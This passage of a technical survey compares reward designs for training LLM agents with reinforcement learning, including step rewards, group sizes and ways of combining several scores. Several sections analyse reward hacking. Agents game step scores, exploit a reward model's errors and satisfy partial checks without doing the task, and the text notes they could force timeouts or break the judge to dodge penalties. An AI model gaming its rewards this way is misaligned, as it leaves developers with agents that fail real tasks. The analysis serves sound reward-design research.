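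Other parts of the setup can affect the final score more than the choice of reward. Similar runs levelled off at around 47% before Pu and colleagues fixed faults that silently corrupted the environment, and comparable methods reached 73% to 74% afterwards. Raising the turn limit from 50 to 100 at test time, with room for a longer transcript, increased the trained agent's score from 79.5% to 83.2% and the untrained model's from 22.8% to 32.4%. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a measure that varies both the number of attempts and the number of turns, for agents trained with either outcome rewards or step credit. If agents are compared at only one turn limit, one that needs more turns could look like one that cannot do the task.

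### Learning speed

The evidence for faster learning is a little more consistent, at least for small models. In Wu and colleagues' training curves, the staged reward raised success fastest in the 1.5B and 3B models. The 1.5B model made little early progress with the success-only reward, yet finished only 1.1 points behind the same model trained with the staged reward. Partial credit seems to have sped up training without changing the final result much.

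*Planner-R1* (2025), which uses the same travel-planning benchmark, also reports that smaller models depend more on detailed rewards, but it finds no measurable benefit from staging alone. The two studies agree that partial credit can help small models learn, but not that developers should remove it gradually.

Wang and Ammanabrolu also say that frequent rewards speed up training. Their TextWorld comparison gives scores only at the end of training, so it doesn't show whether frequent rewards raised the score an agent could eventually reach or only helped it learn faster. If training stopped early, the slower agent would score lower even if it would eventually have caught up. This is less of a problem in Pu and colleagues' comparison, because both agents had almost mastered the training tasks by the last round, when the average training reward was 0.997 with the all-or-nothing reward and 0.999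 with partial credit.

### When every attempt fails

For outcome-only GRPO, a group is informative only if its outcomes differ. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this in a group of n attempts is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

Pu and colleagues use this formula to argue that many apparent failures of outcome rewards come from groups that are too small. At a success rate of 5%, 34% of groups of 8 are informative, compared with 81% of groups of 32. In their experiments, reducing the group size from 32 to 8 cut the final success rate from 79.5% to 63.1%. Leaving out the hardest tasks cut it to 73.5%, although earlier researchers had found such tasks harmful.

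The smaller groups also meant a quarter as many attempts in total, so the 16.4-point loss may be partly due to less training. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would give the smaller groups four times as many tasks or rounds, but they did not run one.

Their remedy also works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. For an 80% chance of an informative group, a task with a 5% success rate needs about 32 attempts, one with 1% about 160, and one with 0.1% about 1,600. The untrained AppWorld model succeeded 22.8% of the time, and groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten rounds. The study therefore supports outcome-only training where success is uncommon, but does not test tasks where the model almost never succeeds.

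Episode length can make success that rare. Suppose a task has 20 parts, the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The agent succeeds about 1.2% of the time, so a group would need about 140 attempts to have an 80% chance of being informative. With 50 parts, it would need about 113,000. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes the same exponential growth, with a simulated task that takes more than 12 million samples to produce one success. In its experiments, outcome-only methods failed to learn at all. Its alternative requires a known solution, from which a language model extracts points in advance, and gives the agent credit for reaching those points.

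Real agents can often correct a mistake, so long episodes are less difficult than this calculation suggests. Outcome rewards worked well for Pu and colleagues even though their training episodes averaged 42.5 turns, about four times the spacing between completion rewards in the TextWorld experiment. They also trained Qwen3.5-9B on software repair, with groups of 16 and up to 80 turns per episode. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. The reward depended only on the outcome, apart from a penalty of 0.2 for attempts that produced no usable patch.

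Wang and Ammanabrolu got a very different result on programming tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B on 90 tasks from SWE-Gym and tested it on 25. With a reward only for passing every test, its score rose only from 4% to 4.2%. With a reward for the share of tests passed, it reached 22%. The model's much lower starting score and the use of only four attempts per group help explain the difference from Pu and colleagues' result. Even if every task had a 4% chance of complete success, only about 15% of groups would have been informative.

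This is the clearest sign in these studies that partial credit can help where outcome-only training never begins to improve the agent. However, the paper describes its SWE-Gym scores as shares of tests passed, while its results table labels them success rates. If the description is right, the second agent was trained directly on the measure used to evaluate it, and may have completely solved far fewer than 22% of the tasks. The reward also came only once, at the end, so the experiment shows the value of distinguishing between failures but doesn't test scoring each step.

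Demonstrations are another way to get training started. None of the untrained models in Wu and colleagues' study solved more than 0.1% of the travel tasks, which would have left outcome-only GRPO with almost nothing to learn from. Training on 1,198 demonstrations raised success to between 6.9% and 19.7%, and the success-only reward then worked at all three model sizes. Partial credit did not guarantee progress. The 3B model reached 25.9% when trained only on hard tasks, compared with 49.9% on a mixture of difficulties, although both runs used the staged reward, which began with detailed credit.

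### Paying for step scores or for more attempts

Scoring steps can partly substitute for making more attempts, since both can reveal differences that the outcomes of a small group of attempts do not. Programmed checks cost almost nothing to run, so a developer who already has reliable ones has little reason to make extra attempts instead. If a language model scores the steps, the choice depends on how much an episode costs to run.

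Pu and colleagues' main run used 259,200 attempts and about 2,690 GPU-hours. Groups of 8 would cut the attempts to 64,800 and save up to three quarters of the GPU-hours (about 2,000, or $4,000 at an assumed $2 per hour). At the prices Fan and colleagues paid, finding the earliest wrong step in each attempt with Claude Sonnet 5 would cost roughly $700 to $1,800, and scoring every step with their decision model would cost less than $70. AppWorld's long transcripts would raise both costs.

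On these rough numbers, step scores could take less compute than larger groups, and the saving would grow with the compute each episode needs. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, so quadrupling the group there would take a lot of compute. But Pu and colleagues' agent scored 16.4 points lower with the smaller groups, and none of these studies tests whether step scores would make up that difference with the same total compute.

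## How can step rewards rise while episode scores fall?

An agent can earn higher step rewards while completing fewer tasks when the rewarded steps stop helping or use up time the agent needs to finish. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) reports a clear case from training an agent to edit film trailers.

### The video-editing experiment

The researchers built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers. They trained the agent on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from the other six. Each task covers one stage of editing a short stretch of trailer. In Content Selection, the agent picks the right shots from a pool. In Narrative Sequencing, it puts shuffled shots in order. In Rough Cut, it decides where each shot starts and ends. In Fine Cut, it adds dialogue, music and transitions, then renders the video.

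The agent has a shell, eight tools for inspecting pictures and sound, and 100 turns to write its result to a file. A missing or invalid file scores 0. A program scores Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing against the released trailer. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judges Fine Cut. Rough Cut combines program and model scores.

A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores individual steps during training. It gives 1 to a step that finds relevant new information, verifies a correction or clearly advances the edit, 0 to routine work, and −1 to errors or persistent repetition. It scores each step three times, and the training program averages the results.

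Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates, with eight attempts at each task. The advantage for step t of attempt i was

A_{i,t} = A_i + λ × (r_{i,t} − μ_t) / σ_t

where A_i is the usual GRPO advantage based on the outcome and r_{i,t} is the step's score. The mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t cover the scores at the same turn number in all the attempts at that task. One run used outcomes alone, with λ = 0. Another kept λ at 0.5 throughout. A third kept it at 0.5 until update 20, then reduced it to zero by update 30.

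| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | All tasks | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Step scores, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Step scores, decayed weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

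The scores are means over four test attempts per task. The last column gives the share of attempts that hit a limit, such as 100 turns, before the agent finished. The 0.46 figure follows from the other scores in its row and the number of tasks of each type.

With the fixed weight, the average step reward kept rising during training, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The trained agent scored 0.482 on Content Selection, barely above the 0.478 it would have earned by selecting every shot in the pool.

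Unfinished attempts probably account for much of the drop in episode scores. If every attempt that hit a limit scored 0, the others averaged about 0.60, well above the outcome-only agent's 0.41. The 0.60 is an upper estimate because some interrupted attempts may have left a valid file. The agent may also have finished the easier tasks more often.

### Why the agent ran out of turns

The fixed-weight agent averaged 82.4 turns per test attempt, compared with 45.1 for the outcome-only agent, and made three times as many tool calls. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the step reward first taught the agent useful habits, such as looking at the footage, and that further training then led it to overuse them.

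The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose that at turn 30, six of the eight attempts inspect new footage and score 1. The other two write their answer file, which the judge treats as a routine file operation and scores 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so the step term adds 0.27 to the advantage for inspecting and subtracts 0.81 for writing the file. If one of those two attempts has an outcome advantage of 0.5, its total advantage for that step is −0.31. Training then makes finishing at that point less likely, even though the attempt was better than average.

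The step term also doesn't account for later consequences. An inspection at turn 30 gets full credit even if the agent runs out of turns 70 steps later, because that failure affects only the outcome term. Unlike potential-based shaping rewards, the step rewards don't cancel over an episode.

The judge's rule against repetition was too narrow to prevent this. It applied only when the agent ran exactly the same shell command three turns in a row, got the same result, and the work was clearly redundant. An agent could avoid the penalty by inspecting slightly different frames each time. The judge also received only ten turns at a time in full, with selected details from earlier ones, so it may have counted some repeated inspections as new work.

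Extra turns seem to have caused more trouble than extra reasoning. The decayed-weight agent wrote more reasoning per turn than the fixed-weight agent (1,035 characters versus 761), but it used fewer turns and hit a limit far less often.

### The longest tasks

Fine Cut was the exception, where even the fixed weight led to a higher score than outcome-only training (0.239 against 0.201). The untrained agent already averaged 87.2 turns on these tasks, so the step reward had little room to make its attempts longer. The fixed-weight agent averaged 84.9. On Narrative Sequencing, by contrast, the average rose from 15.3 turns before training to 84.6.

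Step scores may also have been more useful on Fine Cut because its attempts contained a more even mix of good and bad steps. The step judge rated 16.7% of the untrained agent's Fine Cut steps as positive and 35.8% as negative, compared with 43% to 55% positive and only 9% to 12% negative on the other task types. Outcome-only training gives every step in an attempt the same credit, which is a bigger drawback when step quality varies this much.

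Part of the gain may instead come from preferences that the step judge and the outcome judge share but a human editor does not have. The two judges are different Gemini models, and Fine Cut is the only task type that a language model scores without help from a program.

The experiment had only one training run per scheme, all with the same random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. The rise in unfinished attempts from 0.3% to 44.1% is so large that it is unlikely to be just noise. The decayed-weight agent's overall lead of 0.034 over outcome-only training is much less certain, and nearly 90% of it comes from Fine Cut.

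The decayed-weight run was also not fully independent of the fixed-weight run. It continued from that run's checkpoint at update 20, and the researchers chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight results. A developer with a new task would not know in advance when to reduce the weight.

Zhao and colleagues also tried even denser feedback by training the agent to match, token by token, a copy of the original model that was given information the agent lacked. The agent scored 0.277, slightly below the untrained model, when the copy was given reference answers, and 0.044 when the copy was given a suggestion for each turn. These runs used one attempt per task instead of eight, so they can't be compared fairly with GRPO, but they show that feedback on every token can still produce a poor agent.

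### Related failures in other tasks

*C³* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse when training Qwen3-4B with PPO in WebShop, the simulated online shop. The training included step penalties for invalid actions and repeated queries. Success peaked at 69.0% and later fell to 11.2%, while the share of responses cut off by the length limit rose from 0.2% to 86.2%.

This agent ran out of space in a different way. The median length of its final block of reasoning grew from 328 characters to 8,432, so it often reached the limit on response length before it could act. It completed 7.7 turns per attempt instead of 18.9. The explanation for the video-editing agent does not apply here, because the penalties never rewarded long reasoning. The paper does not establish the cause. The rate of invalid actions stayed fairly stable, so a developer who tracked only that rate would have missed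 the collapse.

A learned step reward can fail because the agent learns to exploit the reward model's errors. In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict step rewards that add up to each attempt's outcome, then trained a WebShop agent on these predictions alone. The predicted reward rose steadily, but the success rate rose and then fell, apparently because training had led the agent towards attempts that the reward model overrated.

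*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. Its step rewards for τ-bench's airline tasks included 0.3 for each read-only lookup. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 54% with these rewards and 68% with outcome rewards. Lookups were about equally common in successful and failed attempts, so there was little reason to reward them. But the researchers attribute 70% of the 14-point gap to a difference in learning rate, which leaves about four points for the rewards and other causes.

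### A bicycle without a pelican, and false zeros

A partial score can also rise without the agent learning the main task. In a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, OpenEnv's maintainers describe two cases and advise developers to inspect an agent's outputs as well as its reward curve. Both cases involve a score for a single response rather than for each step, but the same problems can affect step scores.

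OpenEnv's *Pelican SVG Environment* asks a model to write code for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, without seeing the result. A program checks the drawing's structure, such as whether it has two similar wheels at the same height with something between them and a rider above. Two circles, a bar and any shape where the rider should be get full marks on this check. A separate vision model looks for the pelican's features and judges whether it is riding the bicycle.

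In two runs, OpenEnv trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the structural score alone. The average structural score rose from 0.374 before training to 0.619 in one run and 0.643 in the other. The vision model's score stayed close to zero, at 0.005 before training and 0.008 and 0.014 afterwards. The trained model had learned to produce valid drawings with bicycle-like shapes, but not to draw the bird.

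OpenEnv then included the vision model's score in the reward with a weight of 0.65. After this run, the structural score was 0.321 and the vision score was 0.002. The vision score was zero for almost every drawing, so it gave GRPO almost no differences to learn from.

OpenEnv also attributes the result to the cut in the structure weight from 1 to 0.35. This explanation fails if the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation, because that cancels the weight when only one score varies. Only one run used the vision score, so chance could also explain the result. OpenEnv recommends checking how often a score is above zero for the untrained model before starting a training run.

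In the other case, the software that calculates the reward fails. Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) describes training a model to write programs that paint flowers. If the painting took too long to render or a scoring model did not respond, the attempt received 0, as if the painting were bad. This happened in about 1.5% of attempts overall and in 5.2% of attempts in the worst run.

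With eight attempts per group and independent failures, a 5.2% error rate would put at least one false zero in about 35% of groups. If seven paintings score 0.7 and the eighth gets a false zero, the mean falls to 0.61, so training reinforces the seven and discourages the eighth, which may have been just as good. The errors could also be systematic. Rendering took 69 to 96 seconds and the limit was 90, so elaborate paintings may have timed out more often.

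When the software fails, Hugging Face now gives the attempt no score and leaves it out of its group. This is fairer, but an agent that can cause the failure itself could avoid the penalty for a bad painting by making the attempt time out. When the judge fails, the pelican environment keeps the vision score at zero and flags the attempt so that the training program can retry it or leave it out. If the structural score took over the full weight instead, an agent could raise its reward by breaking the judge.

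### Three ways to limit the damage

Developers can keep using step scores while limiting their influence on the final agent. They can reduce the weight on step scores to zero, use the scores only to find useful attempts, or restrict them to correcting credit for bad steps. These approaches have been tested on different tasks, so the table compares each one with its own baselines:

| Remedy | Test | Outcome only | Step reward used directly | With the remedy |
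|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decayed weight | Video editing, mean score | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| RSPO | WebShop, success with GRPO | 65.1% | Rose, then fell | 70.6% |
| C³ | Search questions, correct answers with PPO | 47.8% | 47.1% | 50.2% |

Decaying the weight is the simplest remedy. It also saves money, because the program no longer needs the step judge once the weight reaches zero. The agent keeps habits it learned earlier, but outcome rewards can then correct the harmful ones. This correction was incomplete in the video-editing experiment, where the agent still hit a limit in 6.2% of attempts, about 20 times the rate with outcome-only training.

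Reward-Swap Policy Optimization (RSPO) trains only a temporary copy of the agent directly on step rewards. After three updates, the copy collects attempts, and RSPO replaces their step rewards with their true outcomes. The main agent then trains on outcomes for three updates, with seven-eighths of the data coming from its own attempts and one-eighth from the copy's most successful ones. The cycle repeats with a new copy. If the copy learns to exploit the step reward but fails the task, its attempts get low outcome scores, so RSPO is unlikely to select them.

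Liu, Guo and colleagues tested RSPO with three training algorithms, two model sizes and two environments. It raised average success in all 12 comparisons, by 1.6 to 12 percentage points. Each average covers three training runs, and some gains are small compared with the variation between runs, but their consistency is encouraging.

With the reported settings, each RSPO cycle uses about 2.3 times as many attempts as three updates of ordinary GRPO, so the method needs much more data than the paper's count of training updates suggests. To test whether the step reward itself helped, the researchers trained the temporary copy on outcomes instead. This version succeeded in 64.1% of WebShop tasks, slightly below ordinary GRPO, so the extra attempts alone do not seem to explain RSPO's gain. The length of the step-reward phase also matters, since using ten updates per phase removed the gain completely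 in a separate test.

C³, short for Confidence-Guided Credit Correction, starts with the advantages that the training algorithm has already calculated. A set of rules finds invalid actions and repeated queries. If a token in one of these actions has a positive advantage A, the program replaces it with

−c × q × A

where c is the average probability that the agent gave to the tokens in the action, and q is the severity of the mistake. An exact repeat has a severity of 1 and a near repeat has 0.5. If the average probability is 0.8 and the advantage is 1.73, an exact repeat gets −1.38. The program leaves negative advantages and all other steps unchanged.

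C³ avoids a problem with ordinary step penalties, which can also affect the credit for nearby steps. In Jian and colleagues' search experiment, penalising repeated queries apparently made them more common. The agent repeated queries in 0.474% of episodes after training with step penalties, compared with 0.159% after outcome-based training and 0.064% with C³.

Repeated queries were too rare in all three agents to account directly for C³'s gain of 2.4 points in correct answers. About two-thirds of that gain came from one of the seven question sets, and the reported error ranges include variation across repeated tests but not across repeated training runs. The difference was larger on WebShop, where the agent with step penalties fell from 69.0% to 11.2% while the agent with C³ fell from 66.2% to 60.8% over the same period.

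Other developers have adopted similar limits. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes training that can reduce or reverse the positive credit for a faulty message but leaves negative credit unchanged. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) keeps a positive reward from a language-model judge but adds programmed checks that can only subtract from the reward. The developers had noticed that an agent could satisfy a requirement for repeated fixes and retests by running the same test command several times.

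C³ only removes credit, so an agent cannot earn extra reward from it. This makes it safer than a reward for inspecting or searching, but less useful when every attempt fails. There is then no positive credit to correct, so C³ cannot identify which failed attempt came closest. Decayed step rewards and RSPO can both provide that guidance. C³'s rules would also miss most of the video-editing agent's extra inspections, since each could be valid and slightly different from the last.

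None of these remedies directly penalizes the agent for using turns, so a developer still has to test the agent with the turn limit it will face in deployment. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* found that a trained agent's advantage over its original model can shrink or reverse when the turn limit is tighter.

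## What do fixed weights between kinds of progress teach an agent?

Many environments reward several kinds of progress at once. An agent that manages an inbox and a calendar might get one score for resolving conflicts, another for keeping good relationships with colleagues and clients, and a third for finishing tasks. The training program needs a single number, so developers usually multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results:

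R = w_1 × conflicts + w_2 × relationships + w_3 × tasks

*Ghostexec* uses fixed weights of this kind, and the video-editing experiment used one to add step scores to outcomes. The weights teach the agent how much of one score it can give up for a gain in another, rather than what percentage of importance each score has.

### Weights as exchange rates

Equal weights on two kinds of progress mean little without the units. Suppose the conflict score counts the clashes removed, the relationship score runs from 0 to 1, and each has a weight of 0.35. The agent clears the 10:00 clash by cancelling the board member's call without explanation, and the relationship score falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The agent gains 0.35 for the clash and loses 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 for the relationship, so its reward rises by 0.14. If the relationship score ran from 0 to 100, the agent would lose 21 for the same cancellation,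 and its reward would fall by 20.65.

Only the ratios between weights matter in GRPO. Doubling every weight doubles both the gaps between attempts' rewards and the standard deviation that GRPO divides them by, so the advantages stay the same.

A code-scoring example in OpenEnv's tutorial gives a weight of 0.7 to the share of tests passed and 0.3 to style. The style score is 1 for tidy code and 0.6 for code with two blank lines in a row. A program that passes all ten tests but has the extra blank line scores 0.88, while a tidy program that passes nine scores 0.93. An agent trained on this reward would score higher by giving up a test for better spacing, a tradeoff that a developer would probably not choose on purpose.

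The problem is older than language-model agents. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) calls it misweighting, where a reward has the right terms but the wrong relative weights. One example is a traffic controller whose reward puts too little weight on acceleration, and therefore on emissions, compared with commuting time. In the paper's simulations of this and other reward faults, more capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one.

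### Weight times spread

Training compares attempts with one another, so a score affects learning only if it differs between them. When the scores vary independently, the variance of the weighted sum is

w_1²σ_1² + w_2²σ_2² + w_3²σ_3²

where σ is the standard deviation, or spread, of each score. Suppose the conflict score varies a lot between attempts, the relationship score varies less and the task score hardly varies:

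| Score | Weight | Spread | Weight × spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 96.0% |
| Relationships | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 3.8% |
| Tasks | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.2% |

The advantages in this group reflect the conflict score almost entirely, although the weights look balanced. For each score to supply a third of the variance, the weights would have to be about 0.04, 0.19 and 0.77. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives a worked example with a similar imbalance, in which one of three rewards accounts for 91.1% of the sum of variances and covariances.

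The spread also changes as the agent learns. *SAW* (He, Bi et al., 2026) trained a small model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for following the required output format. The correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 training steps and came to vary little between attempts. By then, the format reward had barely started to rise. The two weights stayed equal, but most of the useful differences between attempts came from correctness at first and from format later.

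A small spread in a score is fine if every attempt already keeps relationships intact, because the agent then has nothing to learn from that score. The danger is that a rare but serious failure adds little to the average variance.

### When a high score hides a failure

A weighted sum lets strength in one dimension make up for failure in another. For example, three policies might score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on conflicts and relationships in every episode. With weights of w and 1 − w, they earn w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so no choice of weights makes the third policy the best. But only the third policy passes a whole-episode grader that requires at least 0.4 on both scores.

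*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the geometric explanation. Each policy is a point on a graph with one score on each axis. The Pareto front contains the policies that cannot improve on one score without losing on another. Choosing weights is like sliding a straight line inwards until it touches the front, and the line never touches a point in a dent. All three policies here are on the front, but the third is in a dent between the other two.

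An agent could toss a coin before each episode to choose between the first and second policies. Its average scores would be (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the third policy on both counts. If an agent can mix policies freely, the dent disappears for average scores, and Lu and colleagues' objection to weighted sums is much weaker. A company that cares only about total clashes and average goodwill over a year should prefer the coin toss.

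The mixture still fails the grader every time, because each manager gets either a clear calendar but an angry board member, or a happy board member but a double booking. A good result for one manager does not repair the damage to another, so the average across managers is the wrong standard here.

A group of three attempts with these scores shows how much the method of combining them matters. The table uses equal weights and, as in the earlier calendar example, divides by the number of attempts when calculating the standard deviation:

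| Attempt | Scores | Sum, then normalise | Normalise separately, then sum | Take the minimum, then normalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.08 | −0.71 |
| Second | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.08 | −0.71 |
| Third | (0.45, 0.45) | −1.41 | −0.16 | 1.41 |

Ordinary GRPO discourages the only attempt that the grader would pass. Normalising the scores separately weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it. Taking the lower of the two scores in each attempt does reverse it. The program has to take this minimum before averaging, because the minimum of the average scores would again favour the coin toss, by 0.5 to 0.45.

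### An efficiency score that can reward stopping early

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo, describes an agent that operates real mobile phones. Its trajectory reward gives equal weight to progress and quality:

R = 0.5 × (sub-goals reached / necessary sub-goals) + 0.5 × (necessary sub-goals / steps taken)

A language model judges which sub-goals are necessary and which ones the agent has reached. The second term is meant to discourage detours, but its numerator counts all the sub-goals the task requires, including any the agent never reached. An agent that stops early therefore gets a higher quality score, and the formula does not cap this term.

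Suppose a task has eight necessary sub-goals. The last two columns show two possible corrections:

| Attempt | Progress | Quality | Reward as printed | Quality capped at 1 | Quality paid only on completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task in 10 steps | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Completes the task in 20 steps | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reaches four sub-goals in 4 steps, then stops | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
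| Stops after 1 step without reaching any | 0 | 8 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

As printed, the formula gives the highest reward to the agent that does nothing useful. A cap removes the extreme values, but an attempt that stops halfway still scores higher than a slow success. Replacing the numerator with the number of sub-goals reached would not solve this either, since the halfway attempt would still score 0.75. Rewarding efficiency only when the agent completes the task ranks the attempts sensibly.

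The trained agent does not seem to have learned to quit, since reinforcement learning on real phones raised its success rate from 74.9% to 82.0% on the simpler of vivo's two benchmarks. The training program may limit the quality term in a way that the formula omits. A penalty for drifting from the earlier model could also have kept the agent from behaviour as unusual as quitting, and so could the judge's ratings of each action.

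Unlike the training reward, the final grade on vivo's benchmark counts each attempt only as a success or a failure because, according to the report, getting most of the way there "is worth nothing to the user". An agent could therefore raise its training reward by failing faster without raising its benchmark score.

### Normalising each score separately

In January 2026, researchers at NVIDIA proposed a change to how GRPO combines rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that adding the rewards before normalising them can erase differences between groups. Suppose a group contains two attempts, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. In one group, the first attempt earns nothing and the second earns one reward. In another group, the second attempt earns both. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in each case, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the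 size of the gap. (The paper uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of attempts. The earlier formula would give −1 and 1.)

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward within the group, then weights and sums the results. The two groups then get advantages of ±0.71 and ±1.41, so success on both rewards counts for more than success on one. A final normalisation across the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards.

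Separate normalisation also brings each score's influence closer to what its weight suggests. With the earlier weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, the three scores would account for about 37%, 37% and 27% of the variance in any group where all three vary independently.

GDPO does not keep every combination of rewards distinct. Liu and colleagues describe three attempts that earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, and write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. But the second reward is 1 minus the first, so with equal weights the two normalised scores cancel and the advantages are zero. This is reasonable, since equal weights imply that the developer has no preference between the two rewards.

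*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for continuous scores, such as the accuracy and completeness of image captions. If the program adds the scores before normalising them, an attempt's advantage depends only on its total, not on how the total divides between the scores. Normalising each score separately generally avoids this, but the scores are still added afterwards, so one can offset another.

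The evidence that GDPO trains better models is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, average accuracy over five runs rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 39.2% to 40.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model. A second study, by He and colleagues, also found a gain at the smaller size, from 32.6% to 33.8%, but a loss at the larger size, from 36.3% to 35.6%. The two groups used different versions or settings of the same benchmark, so only the differences within each study are comparable.

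Liu and colleagues also tried removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then learned to call tools but never produced the correct format on the benchmark. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Large differences in correctness probably outweighed the format reward in most groups. Even in groups where every attempt was equally correct, format differences probably stayed small without the division.

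Separate normalisation can also amplify noise. In a four-attempt example by He and colleagues, the agent has nearly mastered one dimension, and its scores on it differ by only 0.05 from the average. Normalisation turns these differences into ±1.41, close to the 1.73 for a real success on the other dimension, and this reverses the order of two attempts. The same weakness let tiny prediction rewards ruin training in the household simulation.

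### Lower weights and conditional rewards

Liu and colleagues tested whether developers can control priorities by changing a reward's weight. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

A weight of 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the share of answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. That share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

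A rough calculation suggests why. With equal weights, GDPO training reduced the share of overlong answers from 85.6% to 0.2% and accuracy from 55.4% to 53.1%, so the average length reward rose by 0.854 and the average correctness reward fell by 0.023. Together, these changes raise the weighted sum whenever the length weight is more than about 0.03 times the correctness weight. As the length weight fell, answers to hard problems would get longer first, because brevity reduces accuracy more on those problems. This is approximate because GDPO doesn't exactly maximise the raw weighted sum.

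Paying for length only when the answer was correct had a much larger effect:

| Length reward on AIME | Training method | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Correct short answers only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Correct short answers only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

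A short wrong answer now earned nothing, so the model could not get the easy reward without also getting the hard one. The length weight also became a more reliable control, and lowering it steadily allowed more long answers. The accuracy gain was largest on AIME. With GDPO, accuracy rose by about two points on AMC, another competition set, but was unchanged on MATH and slightly lower on Minerva.

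In the calendar environment, a developer could reward the agent for clearing a clash only if it also tells everyone affected. The weight would then control how much clearing a clash counts among acceptable attempts, without rewarding the agent for cancelling a meeting without telling people.

### Rewards that rise and fall together

Conditional rewards are correlated by design, which is another reason the weights are hard to interpret. If removing a clash also counts as finishing a task, one event earns both the conflict reward and the task reward. With weights of 0.35 and 0.30, it earns 0.65 in total, even if the developer thinks of the two scores as separate.

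Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, calculate this effect for normalised rewards. They first separate the rewards into uncorrelated components that stay as close as possible to the original rewards. The weighted sum then gives these components the weights

effective weights = Σ^(1/2) w

where w is the list of chosen weights and Σ is the matrix of correlations between rewards. For two rewards with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6, the effective weights are 1.11 and 0.79. The first reward was meant to count twice as much as the second but counts only 1.4 times as much.

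Whether this needs correcting depends on what the developer meant the rewards to measure. Adding two rewards is right when they measure separate benefits that often occur together, and the original weights already describe the trade-off. But if both measure much the same thing, the sum counts it twice.

Olaleye and colleagues' method, WAS-PO, multiplies the normalised rewards by Σ^(−1/2) before adding them, which restores the chosen weights on the uncorrelated components. This correction can reverse a reward. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, the method penalises the second reward whenever the correlation exceeds

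2ab / (a² + b²)

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with these weights, the model earned the format reward only if its answer was also correct, and the correlation was about 0.98 early in training. WAS-PO then gave its largest advantages to correct answers in the wrong format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy kept rising.

The method worked better on the weighted training reward in two of three tool-calling settings, but accuracy on new prompts did not improve:

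| Number of rewards | Training reward: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO | Accuracy on new prompts: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

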